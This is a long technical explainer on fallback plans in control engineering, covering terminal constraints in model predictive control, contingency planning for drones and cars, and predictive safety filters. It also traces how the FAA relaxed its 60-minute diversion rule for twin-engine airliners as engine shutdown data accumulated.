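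In the previous section, a three-step controller that had to end at its target lost its plan when the target moved. Köhler and colleagues trace a remedy to work that Limon and others published in 2008. The controller chooses an artificial target along with its actions, and each plan must end at that target or in a safe region around it. The real target appears only in the objective, as a penalty on its distance from the artificial one. Moving the real target therefore can't invalidate a plan, even if the new target is physically impossible, and the controller shifts the artificial target towards the real one as far as its plans allow. According to Köhler and colleagues, this can greatly enlarge the range of workable starting states and permits large changes of target with very short horizons, for little extra computation.

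Köhler and colleagues note that a controller whose plans must end exactly at a resting state stays tolerant of small model errors only if it applies several actions before it plans again. Letting plans end anywhere in a region around the resting state avoids this problem, but the engineer then needs a suitable region for every resting state the controller might choose. In an example they describe, preparing such regions for a simple model of a car took 14 minutes and covered any path within set limits that the car could physically follow. This happened in advance, so the regions were ready when the car had to swerve unexpectedly.

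### Giving the fallback a plan of its own

For a road vehicle, the safe resting state is usually a stop. Braking steadily at a metres per second squared from speed v takes v²/(2a) metres. If the vehicle knows that the next d metres are free, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = √(2ad).

With braking at 5 m/s², the speed limit is 22.4 m/s (about 50 mph) with 50 m of known free space and 31.6 m/s (about 71 mph) with 100 m. Better sensing therefore raises the limit without weakening the rule, and here it saves 13 seconds per kilometre. The price of the sensor should be counted in c, the cost of keeping the fallback. Any delay before braking lowers the limit. If the vehicle takes half a second to react, it travels v/2 metres before braking, and the two limits fall to 20.0 and 29.2 m/s.

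A vehicle with only one plan may drive well below its limit. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s sees 50 m of clear road, and its single plan is to brake evenly to a stop at the end of it. The car starts braking at once, at 2.25 m/s², and slows to 12.75 m/s within a second, although the road ahead is probably clear. Hard braking would stop it in 22.5 m, so it could hold 15 m/s for another 27.5 m, or 1.8 seconds, and by then it would usually have seen more road. To do this, the planner needs a main plan that keeps the car at speed and a backup that brakes hard later.

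The drone planner FASTER (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) computes two trajectories in every cycle. The main one may cross space that the drone's camera hasn't seen, on the assumption that the space is free. The backup leaves the main trajectory at a branch point, stays within space known to be free and ends with the drone stopped. The drone follows the main trajectory only as far as the branch point. If the planner has found a new pair of trajectories by then, the drone flies on. Otherwise it takes the backup. The planner puts the branch point as late as it can, at the last place where the stopping distance v²/(2a) is still shorter than the distance to unseen space.

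Tordesillas and colleagues compared FASTER with a planner restricted to known free space in a simulated flight around a corner, entering at 4.8 m/s. Both planners kept a safe stop available. On the stretch the drone would actually fly, the restricted planner reached 5.06 m/s and FASTER reached 6.02 m/s, which is 19% faster.

| Simulated environment | Earlier planner | FASTER | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
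| Forest (average of ten) | 61.2 s | 29.2 s | 52% |
| Dead end the drone must back out of | 37.6 s | 13.8 s | 63% |
| Cluttered office | 29.7 s | 20.9 s | 30% |

Not all of this comes from the separate backup, because FASTER also divides its path into intervals more flexibly and chooses its direction differently. The corner test better isolates the backup's effect, but it covers only one planning step.

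The researchers also removed the backup and let the drone commit to the main trajectory. Around a corner with an obstacle hidden behind it, the drone succeeded in all five runs with its speed capped at 4 m/s, two of five at 6 m/s and none of five at 8 m/s. With the backup, it succeeded in all fifteen. The five successes at 4 m/s rule out only crash rates above about 45%, with 95% confidence, so removing the backup may not be safe even at that speed. The proof that FASTER never leaves free space assumes an accurate map and a static world. In the real flights, which reached 7.8 m/s, external cameras tracked the drone's position.

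Contingency MPC applies the same idea inside a controller. Alsterda and Gerdes (2021), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, compute a main plan and a backup plan together and require them to share their first action. Only the backup has to avoid a hazard that might appear. Since the controller applies just the shared action, it never has to choose between the plans, and the backup remains available after each step. The plans can also have different cost functions. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019) leaves comfort and fuel out of the backup's cost function because they don't matter in an emergency.

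Alsterda and Gerdes first tried the method on a moving point that pays for vertical movement. The point is ten steps from a barrier that may spring up to a height of 1, and the cost is the sum of its squared moves. A worst-case controller spreads the climb evenly and moves 0.1 at once. In contingency MPC, the shared first move u counts in full, while the rest of the climb, spread over nine steps, counts only in proportion to P, a weight for how likely the emergency is. The cost is

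u² + P × (1 − u)²/9,

which is lowest at u = P/(P + 9). With P at 25%, the first move is 0.027, about a quarter of the worst-case move. The backup must clear the barrier whatever P is, so a wrong P makes the ride more expensive without removing the fallback.

In many simulations where the barrier had a 10% chance of rising at each step, a P of about 25% gave the lowest average cost. Even with P at zero, the method beat the worst-case controller until the chance of the barrier rising passed 84%. But the point, unlike a car, could move any distance in one step, so it could always escape late by using more effort.

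The researchers also tested the method on a two-ton car driving at 12 m/s down a narrow lane beside parked cars, one of which might open a door up to 1 m into its path. The controller moved the car about 11 cm from the centre of the lane while the door was still shut, then steered around it when it opened. With P at zero, the car didn't move over until the door opened, and the swerve needed the most sideways acceleration of any setting. The controller computed both plans within 20 milliseconds. The test was easier than real traffic in one respect, since the researchers gave the controller the door's position, width and opening speed in advance. The controller could also cross the safety limits at a heavy penalty, so the guarantee was weaker on the road than in theory.

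### Checking the actions of another planner

Some systems already have a planner that performs well but can't guarantee safety, such as a program that learns by trial and error. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) adds a predictive safety filter between such a program and the machine. When the program proposes an action, the filter searches for a plan that ends in a terminal set and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposal. It then applies that first action, which is the proposal itself if a valid plan can begin with it. If the filter finds no new plan, it follows the previous one to the terminal set, where a controller that engineers have already checked takes over.

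Suppose a filter for the example reactor plans five minutes ahead, and each plan must end within 2 degrees of zero deviation. After the first action, four minutes remain, which is enough to return to that range from any deviation up to 3.55. At deviations up to 2.13, the filter allows every action the jacket can take, even full heating. At a deviation of 3, full heating would raise the deviation to 4.6, so the filter replaces it with slight cooling of 0.05.

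If the program keeps asking for full heating, the reactor settles at 3.55 and the filter overrides the program every minute, so the reactor is safe but runs badly. Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that the filter only has to keep a system safe and may not control it well. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) raise the same problem for automated cars in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*. They compare earlier approaches and argue that a planner that ignores the filter will lead to uncomfortable or inefficient interventions. Their own planner considers a hopeful future in which no hidden vehicle appears, but keeps a safe response available for every position that a hidden, law-abiding vehicle could reach. In a simulation with a blocked view, they report less cautious driving with the same safety guarantee.

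Their method also increases the known free space used in the stopping formula. If the sensors showed an empty side road a moment ago, no law-abiding vehicle can have crossed all of it since, so part of the hidden area is still free. As an example of the problems blocked views cause in practice, Nyberg and colleagues cite Apple's 2023 report to California's vehicle regulator, which listed 11 cases in which an obstructed sensor forced the safety driver to take over.

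Engineers also use fail-safe trajectories to check road vehicles. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component that proposes a manoeuvre must supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. The planned trajectory must be physically possible and lawful, and the fail-safe one must also avoid every place that other traffic could occupy under worst-case assumptions. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, credits Pek and Althoff with ways to do the underlying calculations during the drive. In 2018 they proposed estimating the set of states in which a car can stay safe, erring toward too small a set. In 2021 they added a method of verifying plans with convex optimization, which computers can do quickly and reliably.

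The review classes this kind of supervision as task-terminating. A car that takes a fail-safe trajectory gives up its task, whereas a car that steers around a door continues its journey. Fail-safe trajectories are therefore easier to justify where the vehicle rarely needs them. The published gains can't be used to rank these designs, because the tests used different vehicles, baselines and measures.

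All of these checks depend on a model of the system. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor errors in the model can make a predictive safety filter fail. They propose a second calculation that steers the system back to states where the original filter works. This calculation always has a solution because it penalizes plans that break the limits instead of ruling them out.

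### Where a separate fallback saves little

A separate backup helps only while the vehicle has time to change course later. In the moving-point example, with n steps left and a barrier that could be 1 unit high on arrival, the shared first move is P/(P + n − 1). With two steps left and P at 25%, that is 0.2, while the worst-case controller moves 0.5. With one step left, both move 1 for any P above zero, because the shared action is then the whole plan.

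In Alsterda and Gerdes's example, a car door that opens 1 m at 2 m/s takes half a second, during which the approaching car travels 6 m. The controller uses that half-second to pass closer to the closed door. If the door could open instantly, the car would have to stay clear of the whole area the door could cover. The method also gains little when information comes late. In *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (2024), plans for different behaviours of other vehicles share the same actions until a set branching time. The later that time, the longer the same actions have to suit every possible future. If branching happens only at the end of the horizon, the planner has only one worst-case plan.

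A vehicle close to its speed limit has the opposite problem, because its backup must begin almost at once. With 50 m of clear space and braking at 5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s has half a second before it must brake, and a car at 22.4 m/s has none. Tordesillas and colleagues describe this trade-off for drones. If the branch point is too close to the drone, the drone has no time to replan and may have to follow its old trajectory into the braking phase, which slows it down, but if the point is too close to unseen space, the planner may not find a backup.

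Letting a plan end at any resting state can also fail when the controller can't reach the useful ones. Fagiano and Teel's pendulum can rest within about 27 degrees of upright or of hanging straight down, but not in between. With a horizon of 60 steps, no plan from the lower group reached the upper one, so the pendulum swung back and forth near the bottom indefinitely, even though every plan ended safely. With a fixed target, the controller would have found no plan, and an engineer would have noticed at once. An engineer who allows any resting state should therefore also test whether the system reaches its goal.

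Elsewhere the nearest resting state may not be safe. According to the 2026 review, a fail-safe manoeuvre may itself cause a collision when other road users break the rules. A level crossing is never a safe place to stop, so the planner has to treat the whole crossing as one segment and enter only when there is a free car's length on the far side. Better sensing can show sooner whether that space is free, but it doesn't make stopping on the crossing safe.

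## When control engineers drop the terminal constraint, and what they rely on instead

Most industrial controllers that use MPC have no terminal constraint. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, notes that most applications in chemical plants and other process industries, the largest users of the method, leave it out. Köhler and colleagues explain in their 2023 overview that MPC began in those industries without theoretical guarantees, and that many implementations still lack properly designed terminal conditions.

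### Why they leave it out

One obstacle to using a terminal constraint is the design work. An industrial controller may handle hundreds of state variables and thousands of constraints, and Mayne points out that nobody can reliably compute the usual kind of terminal set for problems that large. A car maker can pay experts to design one controller for a whole fleet, but chemical plants differ from each other. The operators who look after a plant's controller also need to understand what it is doing, and they are not control experts.

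The standard design method also starts from a linear approximation of the plant around its target, and for some machines that approximation doesn't work. A parked car can't move sideways, for example, so in a linear model of the car in its parking space, no control input can correct a sideways error.

Terminal constraints also make it harder to change targets. An engineer computes a terminal set for a particular target, so a new target may need a new set. If the plant can't reach the new target, a controller whose plan must end there can't find one. Artificial targets solve this, but they complicate the design. A controller without a terminal constraint doesn't need them. With a long enough horizon, it brings the plant close to the steady state nearest the target.

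The model may also be wrong. If the raw material differs from what the model assumes, a reactor can drift into a state from which no plan meets the terminal constraint. The controller then has no plan to apply, and the engineers need a separate recovery procedure. Process engineers avoid this by making limits on the state soft, so that a plan may cross a limit but is penalized for it. If all the state limits are soft, the controller has a plan from every state.

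### Mayne's defence and the opposing case

Mayne has defended terminal conditions since 2013. He accepts that industry mostly does without them, but he doesn't think this shows that other controllers don't need them. Process engineers avoid all hard limits on the state, including the terminal constraint. Mayne writes that it "makes no sense" to keep hard limits on temperature or pressure and drop only the terminal constraint. A controller designed that way can still reach a state from which no plan satisfies its limits, which the terminal constraint would have prevented.

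He also argues that an engineer who wants both hard limits and recursive feasibility, the guarantee that a plan will always exist, needs a terminal constraint in some form. It can be explicit in the planning problem, or implicit, when the plans end in a control invariant set without being required to. This is because a controller can always find a plan only if the system stays in states from which the controller can keep meeting the limits, and those states form a control invariant set.

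In a series of papers from 2008 onwards, Grüne and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, a controller with no terminal set and no terminal cost (the penalty on a plan's end state) still brings the plant to its target if the horizon is long enough. The engineer needs only the model, the limits and a cost function. Mayne doesn't dispute the mathematics, and he lists a sufficiently long horizon as another way to ensure stability. The practical question is whether an engineer can find out how long the horizon must be, and for which starting states.

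### How long is long enough

Whether engineers can drop the terminal constraint depends on the plant's cost-controllability constant, γ. Let ℓ(x) be the lowest possible cost of a single step from state x. A plant has constant γ if, from every state x and for every horizon, the cheapest plan costs at most γ × ℓ(x). With γ = 10, the total cost of correcting a deviation is at most ten times the lowest possible cost of the current step. This holds, for example, if some sequence of actions from each state cuts the cost by 10% at every step, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10.

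Köhler and colleagues describe three ways to calculate a horizon from γ. The simplest starts with an N-step plan that costs at most γ × ℓ(x) in total. At least one of its steps costs at most the average, γ × ℓ(x)/N. The controller can follow the old plan to that step and start a fresh plan there, which costs at most γ times as much as the step, or γ² × ℓ(x)/N. If N is greater than γ², the fresh plan costs less than ℓ(x), the cost of the step just completed. The predicted cost therefore falls in every cycle, and the plant approaches its target.

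The second argument relies on the remaining cost of a plan falling at every step to at most (γ − 1)/γ of its previous value. With γ = 10, that is at most 90%, so the last step of a long plan adds very little cost, and so does a replacement for it. The required horizon falls to about 2γ ln γ. Grüne and colleagues then calculated the worst case over all cost sequences consistent with a given γ, which reduced the horizon to about γ ln γ. This method of proof cannot give a smaller bound from γ alone.

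| γ | γ² | 2γ ln γ | γ ln γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 46 | 23 |
| 74 | 5,476 | 637 | 319 |

A horizon just above the bound guarantees that the plant reaches its target, but the total cost of the run can still be very high. The second argument also limits that cost. With γ = 10, the exact calculation guarantees stability for horizons of 44 steps or more, and a horizon of 66 steps guarantees a total cost at most 11% above the optimum.

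In the jacketed reactor from the earlier sections, γ varies widely with the deviation from the target temperature. Near the target, the total cost of the best recovery is 1.95 times the cost of the current step. The third bound is then about 1.3, so a horizon of two steps is enough, and the reactor's controller did need two. At a deviation of 4 degrees the ratio is 5.2 and the bound is nearly 9 steps, and at 4.9 degrees the ratio is about 15 and the bound is 42 steps. At 5 degrees, where the jacket can only hold the temperature steady, no finite γ exists. Yet the two-step controller recovers from every deviation below 5 degrees. The bound has to cover the worst plant with a given γ, and most plants are easier to control.

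The last row of the table comes from *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost* (Köhler and Allgöwer, 2021), which studied a simulated system of four connected water tanks with a controller that acts every three seconds. The tanks are stable if left alone, but a controller without terminal conditions can destabilise them if its horizon is too short. Köhler and Allgöwer calculated that γ is at most 74. With that bound, the second type of argument requires a horizon of more than 600 steps, or half an hour. A tighter analysis, with a large extra weight in the cost and 20 actions applied before each new plan, still requires 132 steps, or almost seven minutes.

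### What the guarantee no longer covers

With a terminal constraint, a valid plan at the start guarantees a valid plan in every later cycle, as long as the model is right. Without the constraint, engineers first prove that the predicted cost keeps falling, and conclude from this that the plant stays among states with valid plans. They therefore have to limit the predicted cost of the starting states, and a higher limit requires a longer horizon.

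The guarantee doesn't cover starting states above the ceiling, even if the controller can find a plan from them. Fink's moving object started above the ceiling, and after five cycles its controller could no longer find a plan.

Köhler and colleagues cite examples in which a controller without terminal conditions is stable at one horizon and unstable at a longer one. So an engineer who has tested such a controller at a horizon of 20 steps can't assume it will work at 25. A finite horizon can cause instability even in simple systems that are stable on their own, such as water tanks or a weight on a damped spring.

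For some plants, the cost function matters more than the horizon. Some plants first move the wrong way when the controller pushes them towards a target. For any finite horizon, the controller of such a plant will be unstable if the cost function's penalty on control effort is too small. Other plants run best in a cycle instead of at a steady state. Müller and Grüne showed in 2016 that the running cost of such a plant can be arbitrarily far from the best possible, however long the horizon. One remedy is to apply several actions from each plan before planning again.

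### Two tests in which removing it did harm

Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2019), in *A nonlinear model predictive control framework using reference generic terminal ingredients*, simulated a car at 20 m/s making two quick lane changes, as if to avoid an obstacle. The controllers planned ten steps of 2 milliseconds each, and the car travels 40 cm over the ten steps. One controller had a terminal region and a terminal cost, another had neither, and a third had to end each plan exactly on the reference path. The table shows each result as a multiple of the first controller's.

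| Measure | Region and cost | No terminal conditions | Terminal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total running cost | 1 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Error in the car's motion | 1 | 30 | 0.13 |
| Error in the controls | 1 | 0.48 | 4,500 |
| Steps needed to match the first controller | 10 | 23 | 59 |
| Extra computing at that horizon | none | 100% | 300% |

The controller without terminal conditions steered too gently, and its position error kept growing. The terminal-point controller followed the path most closely, but did so by swinging the controls violently back and forth. Its very high total cost therefore reflects the penalty the researchers placed on control effort.

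The researchers were testing their own design, and a horizon of 20 milliseconds suits a controller with terminal conditions, which represent the time after the horizon. With 23 steps, the controller without terminal conditions did about as well. In this test, terminal conditions therefore halved the computing needed for the same result, but they required about an hour of computing in advance. The researchers removed the terminal cost and the terminal region together, so the test can't show which of them mattered. Each plan took about 13 milliseconds to compute, and the controller would have needed to be at least six times faster to steer a real car.

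In the other test, the simulated reactor from *Robust MPC with Zone Tracking*, described earlier, settled more slowly without a terminal constraint and broke the hard temperature limits that every plan was supposed to respect. This probably happened because the controller had steered into states from which no valid plan existed, the failure Mayne warns about. The setup made this more likely, since the cheapest operating point lay on the edge of the target zone and the feed varied at random.

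That comparison used a horizon of three steps, while most of the study's other simulations used five. It doesn't show whether a longer horizon would have prevented the violations. Both tests support the narrow conclusion that removing terminal conditions is harmful when the horizon is short.

### Keeping part of the terminal conditions

Engineers can drop the terminal constraint but keep the terminal cost. They still design a terminal set to match that cost, but leave the set out of the planning problem. In 2006, Limon and colleagues showed that a controller with a terminal cost often meets the terminal constraint even when the planning problem doesn't require it to.

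The proof has two steps. Suppose the cheapest plan from some state ends outside the terminal set. Then it can't have entered the set on the way, because from inside the set it would have been cheaper to stay there. So every step of the plan lies outside the set, where each step costs at least some amount d. The terminal cost at its end is also more than λ × β, where β is the terminal cost at the edge of the set and λ is an extra weight chosen by the engineer. A plan of N steps that ends outside therefore costs more than

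N × d + λ × β.

If the optimal plan from a state has a cost no greater than this bound, the plan must end inside the terminal set. An engineer can check this using the cost the controller already computes.

Applying the rule to the example reactor with a five-minute horizon shows the effect of the weight. The terminal set is all deviations of up to 1.26 degrees, the range in which the best simple correction stays within the jacket's power.

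| Weight λ on the terminal cost | Largest deviation with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 3.19 |
| 100 | 3.47 |
| Explicit terminal constraint | 3.50 |

With a large enough weight, the implicit constraint covers almost the same range as the explicit one, and it behaves better outside that range. At a deviation of 3.6, the controller with the explicit constraint has no plan, while the other still applies full cooling and recovers, though this rule does not guarantee the recovery. The drawback of a large weight is that the choice of plan depends more on where the plan ends and less on the cost accumulated along the way.

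This method still requires a terminal cost, which can be hard to design. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez and colleagues (2026) replace it with extra planning steps. The controller plans N steps with the normal cost, then a tail of M more steps whose cost it multiplies by λ. If the tail is long enough to stabilise the plant near its target, and λ is large enough to make up for the tail's finite length, the weighted tail serves as a terminal cost and the argument of Limon and colleagues applies.

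As λ grows, the guarantee comes to cover every state from which the controller can reach a chosen neighbourhood of the target in N steps. The engineer doesn't have to design a terminal set or a controller for it, but the computer has to choose M more actions each cycle. The running cost is guaranteed to be at most λ times the best possible cost, so this bound also loosens as λ rises. At λ = 100 it is too loose to be very informative, even if the actual run is nearly optimal.

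Köhler and Allgöwer use a tail that needs less computing because the controller follows a simple correction rule, chosen in advance, so a longer tail adds no new decisions. For the four tanks, they could guarantee stability with five freely chosen steps and a tail of 25, a total of 30 steps instead of 132. Two pumps feed the tanks, so the computer chooses 10 numbers per cycle instead of 264. The guarantee covers a limited range of starting states. A longer tail widens that range only up to a point, and going further requires more free steps.

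Grüne and Zanon (2026), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, show how simple a terminal cost can be. One of their examples is a system in which a deviation doubles at each step unless the controller acts:

x⁺ = 2x + u, with a cost of u² per step.

The cost includes only control effort, so the optimal plan is to do nothing, and the deviation grows without limit however long the horizon is. Grüne and Zanon prove that a terminal cost of a × x² stabilises this system for any a above zero, if the horizon is long enough. Working through the example gives a horizon of two steps for a = 1, three for a = 0.1 and five for a = 0.01. The terminal cost doesn't need to be accurate, but a poor one needs a longer horizon.

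An engineer could also stabilise this system with hard limits on x. The controller then settles at some distance from the target, and this distance grows with the permitted range. In a more complicated example with a horizon of three steps, Grüne and Zanon compared a well-chosen terminal cost with a terminal point constraint. The controller with the constraint approached the target somewhat faster, but the two runs were otherwise very similar.

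Their theorem is less useful to someone who needs a fallback, because it assumes that the controller can bring the plant to its target at a limited cost from every permitted state. A plant with hard limits and dead ends doesn't meet that assumption, so the engineer has to exclude the dead ends first. The theorem answers the objection that terminal costs are hard to design, but not Mayne's point about hard limits.

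### What to check before dropping the constraint

1. List the hard limits on the state. If every limit can be soft, the controller can't run out of plans, and only stability and cost remain to check. A soft limit suits a product-quality target, but not the pressure at which a vessel bursts.

2. Check that the cost function penalises every deviation that matters. If it doesn't, add a terminal cost, because a longer horizon may not help.

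3. Estimate γ over the states in which the plant will really start, including the worst ones, and compare γ ln γ with the horizon that the computer can handle between cycles. If the horizon is shorter, use a terminal cost or a tail, or keep the constraint.

4. Write down the starting states that the guarantee covers. If the plant sometimes starts outside them, estimate how often and what a failure there would cost, and count this as part of the loss in the break-even rule.

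5. Simulate whole runs from the edges of the operating range, with disturbances as large as the plant will meet, and record every cycle in which the controller finds no plan. Run these tests at the horizon that the plant will use, and repeat them whenever someone changes the horizon, the cost function or the model.

6. Decide in advance what the plant does when the controller finds no plan. Without a terminal constraint, the rest of the old plan may end anywhere, so a hard limit needs a separate recovery procedure, and the engineers have to test it from the states in which plans run out.

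## Pricing a diversion rule in airline routes, and relaxing it on evidence

Since 1953, US regulations have barred twin-engine airliners from routes with any point more than 60 minutes' flying time from an adequate airport, measured in still air at cruising speed on one engine. Airlines need authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to exceed that limit.

If one engine fails, the fallback is to fly to an airport on the remaining engine and land. The rule limits how long that flight, the diversion, may take. An engineer can remove the terminal constraint from a controller and see it fail in simulation, but regulators could not run that kind of test with passengers on board. They therefore relaxed the 60-minute rule in steps, and from 1985 they made those steps depend on evidence about the engines.

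The limit suited the aircraft of its day. FlightGlobal notes that the twins of 1953 flew only marginally on one engine and that engine failures were common. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of the rule, reports that piston engines in 1952 failed about once every 4,000 hours. Twins of that period lacked the range to cross oceans, so the rule prevented almost nothing airlines wanted to do. It began to constrain airlines when manufacturers built twin-engine jets that could fly long distances, such as the Airbus A300 in the 1970s and the Boeing 767 in 1982.

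### What the rule cost

On 1 February 1985, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flew a 767 from Boston to Paris with permission to go up to 75 minutes from an airport. DeSantis reports that raising the limit from 60 to 75 minutes shortened the route by 76 nautical miles. The flight still took 20 to 30 minutes longer than a direct flight would have. The 767 burned about 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, 7,000 pounds less than the three-engine Lockheed L-1011 that usually flew the route.

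These figures give a rough estimate of the flight time the rule added. At 480 knots, 76 nautical miles take nearly ten minutes, so a 767 that kept to the 60-minute limit would have flown 30 to 40 minutes longer than on the direct route. The TWA flight lasted about six and a half hours, so the direct flight would have taken a little over six.

| Compared with a 767 flying direct | Extra fuel per flight |
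|---|---|
| 767 within 75 minutes of an airport | 3,300–5,000 lb |
| 767 within 60 minutes of an airport | 4,900–6,600 lb |
| L-1011 flying direct | about 43,000 lb |

An airline that met the rule by using a three-engine aircraft therefore burned six to nine times as much extra fuel as one that took the detour in a twin. Not all of the 43,000 pounds was due to the rule, which was responsible only where it changed the airline's choice of aircraft. The L-1011 had more seats, and an airline could fly some long routes in a twin without breaking the limit. The Israeli airline El Al, for example, began non-stop 767 flights from Montreal to Tel Aviv in 1984 within the 60-minute rule. On flights from the US mainland to Hawaii, which need a limit of more than 150 minutes, the rule alone ruled out twins because no detour could have kept them within the limit.

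DeSantis also reports that a flight from St Louis to Paris cost $56,000 on a Boeing 747 with 370 seats and $30,000 on a 767 with 190. The 747 was slightly cheaper per seat, at $151 against $158. But an airline with 190 passengers would save $26,000 by using the 767, and the 747 would need at least 355 passengers to beat a full 767 on cost per passenger. A 747 that is 70% full still uses about 95% of its normal fuel. The rule was therefore most expensive on routes with few passengers, where the alternatives were a large aircraft with empty seats or no direct flight.

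### Boeing's case, and who stood to gain

Boeing approached the FAA about changing the rule in 1980. Lynn Helms, the agency's head, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine aircraft fly long routes over water. He worried less about engine reliability than about flying on after an engine failed. The aircraft has to descend, often to altitudes where ice forms, and the remaining engine must keep it flying while also powering the electrical and hydraulic systems and the de-icing.

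Dick Taylor, a Boeing vice-president, set out the company's case in a 1983 paper, arguing that a third or fourth engine helps only when two engines fail for unrelated reasons. In July of that year, an Air Canada 767 took off with half the fuel it needed because of a unit conversion error. Both engines stopped, as any extra engines would have, and the captain glided to a former air force base.

To meet Helms's concern, Taylor proposed extra sources of electrical and hydraulic power, ice protection that works on one engine, and cargo-hold fire suppression that lasts as long as the diversion. He also wanted airlines to replace parts at fixed intervals instead of waiting for signs of wear. According to DeSantis, the extra power sources and fire suppression reportedly won Helms over before he left office in January 1984.

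Airlines in other countries had also flown A300s across the North Atlantic and the Indian Ocean since 1976, under a 90-minute limit recommended by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. That limit was measured with all engines running and is roughly equivalent to 120 minutes on one engine.

Several of the companies involved had aircraft to sell. Boeing wanted a market for the 767. McDonnell Douglas, which made the three-engine DC-10 and had no long-range twin, warned of a "totally new risk" and said that economic gain could never outweigh the possible consequences of relaxing the rule too early. Airbus defended the 90-minute limit while its A300 depended on it. In the 1990s, while selling the four-engine A340 against Boeing's twin-engine 777, Airbus opposed letting the 777 fly routes with long diversion times from its first day in service.

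Pilots had no commercial interest in selling aircraft, but their own safety was at stake. A representative of the British pilots' association said the change would amount to allowing single-engine passenger flights over water, when regulators didn't allow them even over land. The international pilots' federation later proposed conditions much like Boeing's, and wanted them to apply to three- and four-engine aircraft as well.

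### The conditions for 120 minutes

In June 1985 the FAA issued guidance under which an airline could fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. The aircraft had to meet design standards for its backup systems, and there were three numerical conditions:

- The type of engine, on that type of aircraft, had to have run for about 250,000 hours in service.
- It had to have at most 0.05 shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine hours, or one in 20,000 hours.
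- The airline had to have flown that combination of aircraft and engine for 12 consecutive months.

When the FAA published its draft in 1984, the 767 with Pratt & Whitney engines had accumulated 276,920 hours. The version with General Electric engines had 191,400, so it didn't yet qualify.

An engine at the limit would shut down 12 or 13 times in 250,000 hours. That is enough to tell a good engine from a bad one, but not to measure the rate precisely. After 12 shutdowns, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08 per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. The condition was safer than this suggests because approval wasn't final. The FAA (2007) says it monitors the shutdown rate of the whole world fleet, asks the manufacturers for corrections if the rate rises above the target, and can withdraw the approval.

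Boeing collected reports from the first 13,000 extended flights, between May 1985 and December 1986. They included 25 events, in which 21 flights turned back or diverted and four continued to their destinations. Six of the events happened more than 60 minutes from an airport, about one for every 2,200 flights. An FAA official admitted being a little surprised at how often engines had trouble in the first six months. In three cases, maintenance problems caused oil shortages that forced the crew to shut down an engine. In one of them, mechanics had left a gearbox part loose.

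### Estimating the chance of a double failure

The aircraft completed the diversions safely, but 13,000 flights without a disaster can only rule out, with 95% confidence, a disaster rate above about one in 4,300 flights. Regulators wanted a rate thousands of times lower, below 6 in 100 million, and showing that directly would take about 50 million flights without a disaster. At the 1,000 extended flights a day that airlines had reached by 2004, this would take 137 years. Regulators therefore measured how often one engine stops and used that rate to calculate how often two would stop.

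Simpson and Ausrotas (1987), in *A review of extended-range operations by transport aircraft*, a study for the FAA, call the event they were concerned about a "double independent failure". One engine stops, and the other then fails for an unrelated reason before the aircraft reaches an airport. Let λ be the chance that an engine stops in any hour, T the hours of cruise and D the hours of diversion. The chance that either engine stops during the cruise is about 2λT, and the chance that the other then stops during the diversion is λD. The chance of both is

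2λT × λD = 2λ²TD.

At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance that one of two engines shuts down during a six-hour cruise is 0.0006, and the chance that the other shuts down during a two-hour diversion is 0.0001. Multiplying them gives a double shutdown on 6 in 100 million flights. With the piston engines of 1952, which failed once per 4,000 hours, the chances are 0.003 and 0.0005, and the product is 1.5 in a million, 25 times higher.

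| Engines and diversion limit | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Cruise | Double failures per 100 million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 piston engines, 60 minutes | 0.25 | 6 hours | 75 |
| 1952 piston engines, 120 minutes | 0.25 | 6 hours | 150 |
| Jets at the 1985 threshold, 120 minutes | 0.05 | 6 hours | 6 |
| Jets at the 1988 threshold, 180 minutes | 0.02 | 6 hours | 1.4 |
| Jets at 0.01, 330 minutes | 0.01 | 14 hours | 1.5 |

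By this estimate, a jet that just met the 1985 threshold and flew two hours from an airport had about a twelfth of the risk of a piston twin that obeyed the original 60-minute rule. The estimated risk rises with the square of the shutdown rate but in direct proportion to the diversion time, so halving the rate allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk. When the FAA extended the limit from 120 to 180 minutes, a rate of 0.041 would have kept the risk constant, but the FAA required 0.02. For diversions longer than 180 minutes, ICAO asks for a rate below 0.01 across the world fleet.

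The estimate is rough. It is too high because it assumes that every shutdown happens at the farthest point from an airport, but too low because the remaining engine has to work harder than usual and the limit assumes still air. DeSantis reports that Simpson and Ausrotas warned that strong headwinds could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more, when the cargo hold's fire suppression might last only a few minutes beyond the 120-minute limit. They also found it odd that airlines could fly an approved diversion for the first time with passengers on board, since the FAA didn't require test flights on one engine.

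The break-even rule compares the estimated risk with the cost of the detour. At the 1985 threshold, moving the limit from 60 to 120 minutes adds about 3 double failures per 100 million six-hour flights. If the loss of an airliner is valued at $1 billion, the added risk costs $30 a flight. A 767 flight from St Louis to Paris cost $30,000 and took about eight and a half hours. At roughly $3,500 an hour, a detour of 30 to 40 minutes costs between $1,800 and $2,300. The added risk would have to be about 60 times the estimate for the detour to be worth keeping. This counts only double engine failures, so the case for relaxing the rule depends on how far the estimate could be wrong and on what else can force an aircraft to land.

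### Failures that stop both engines

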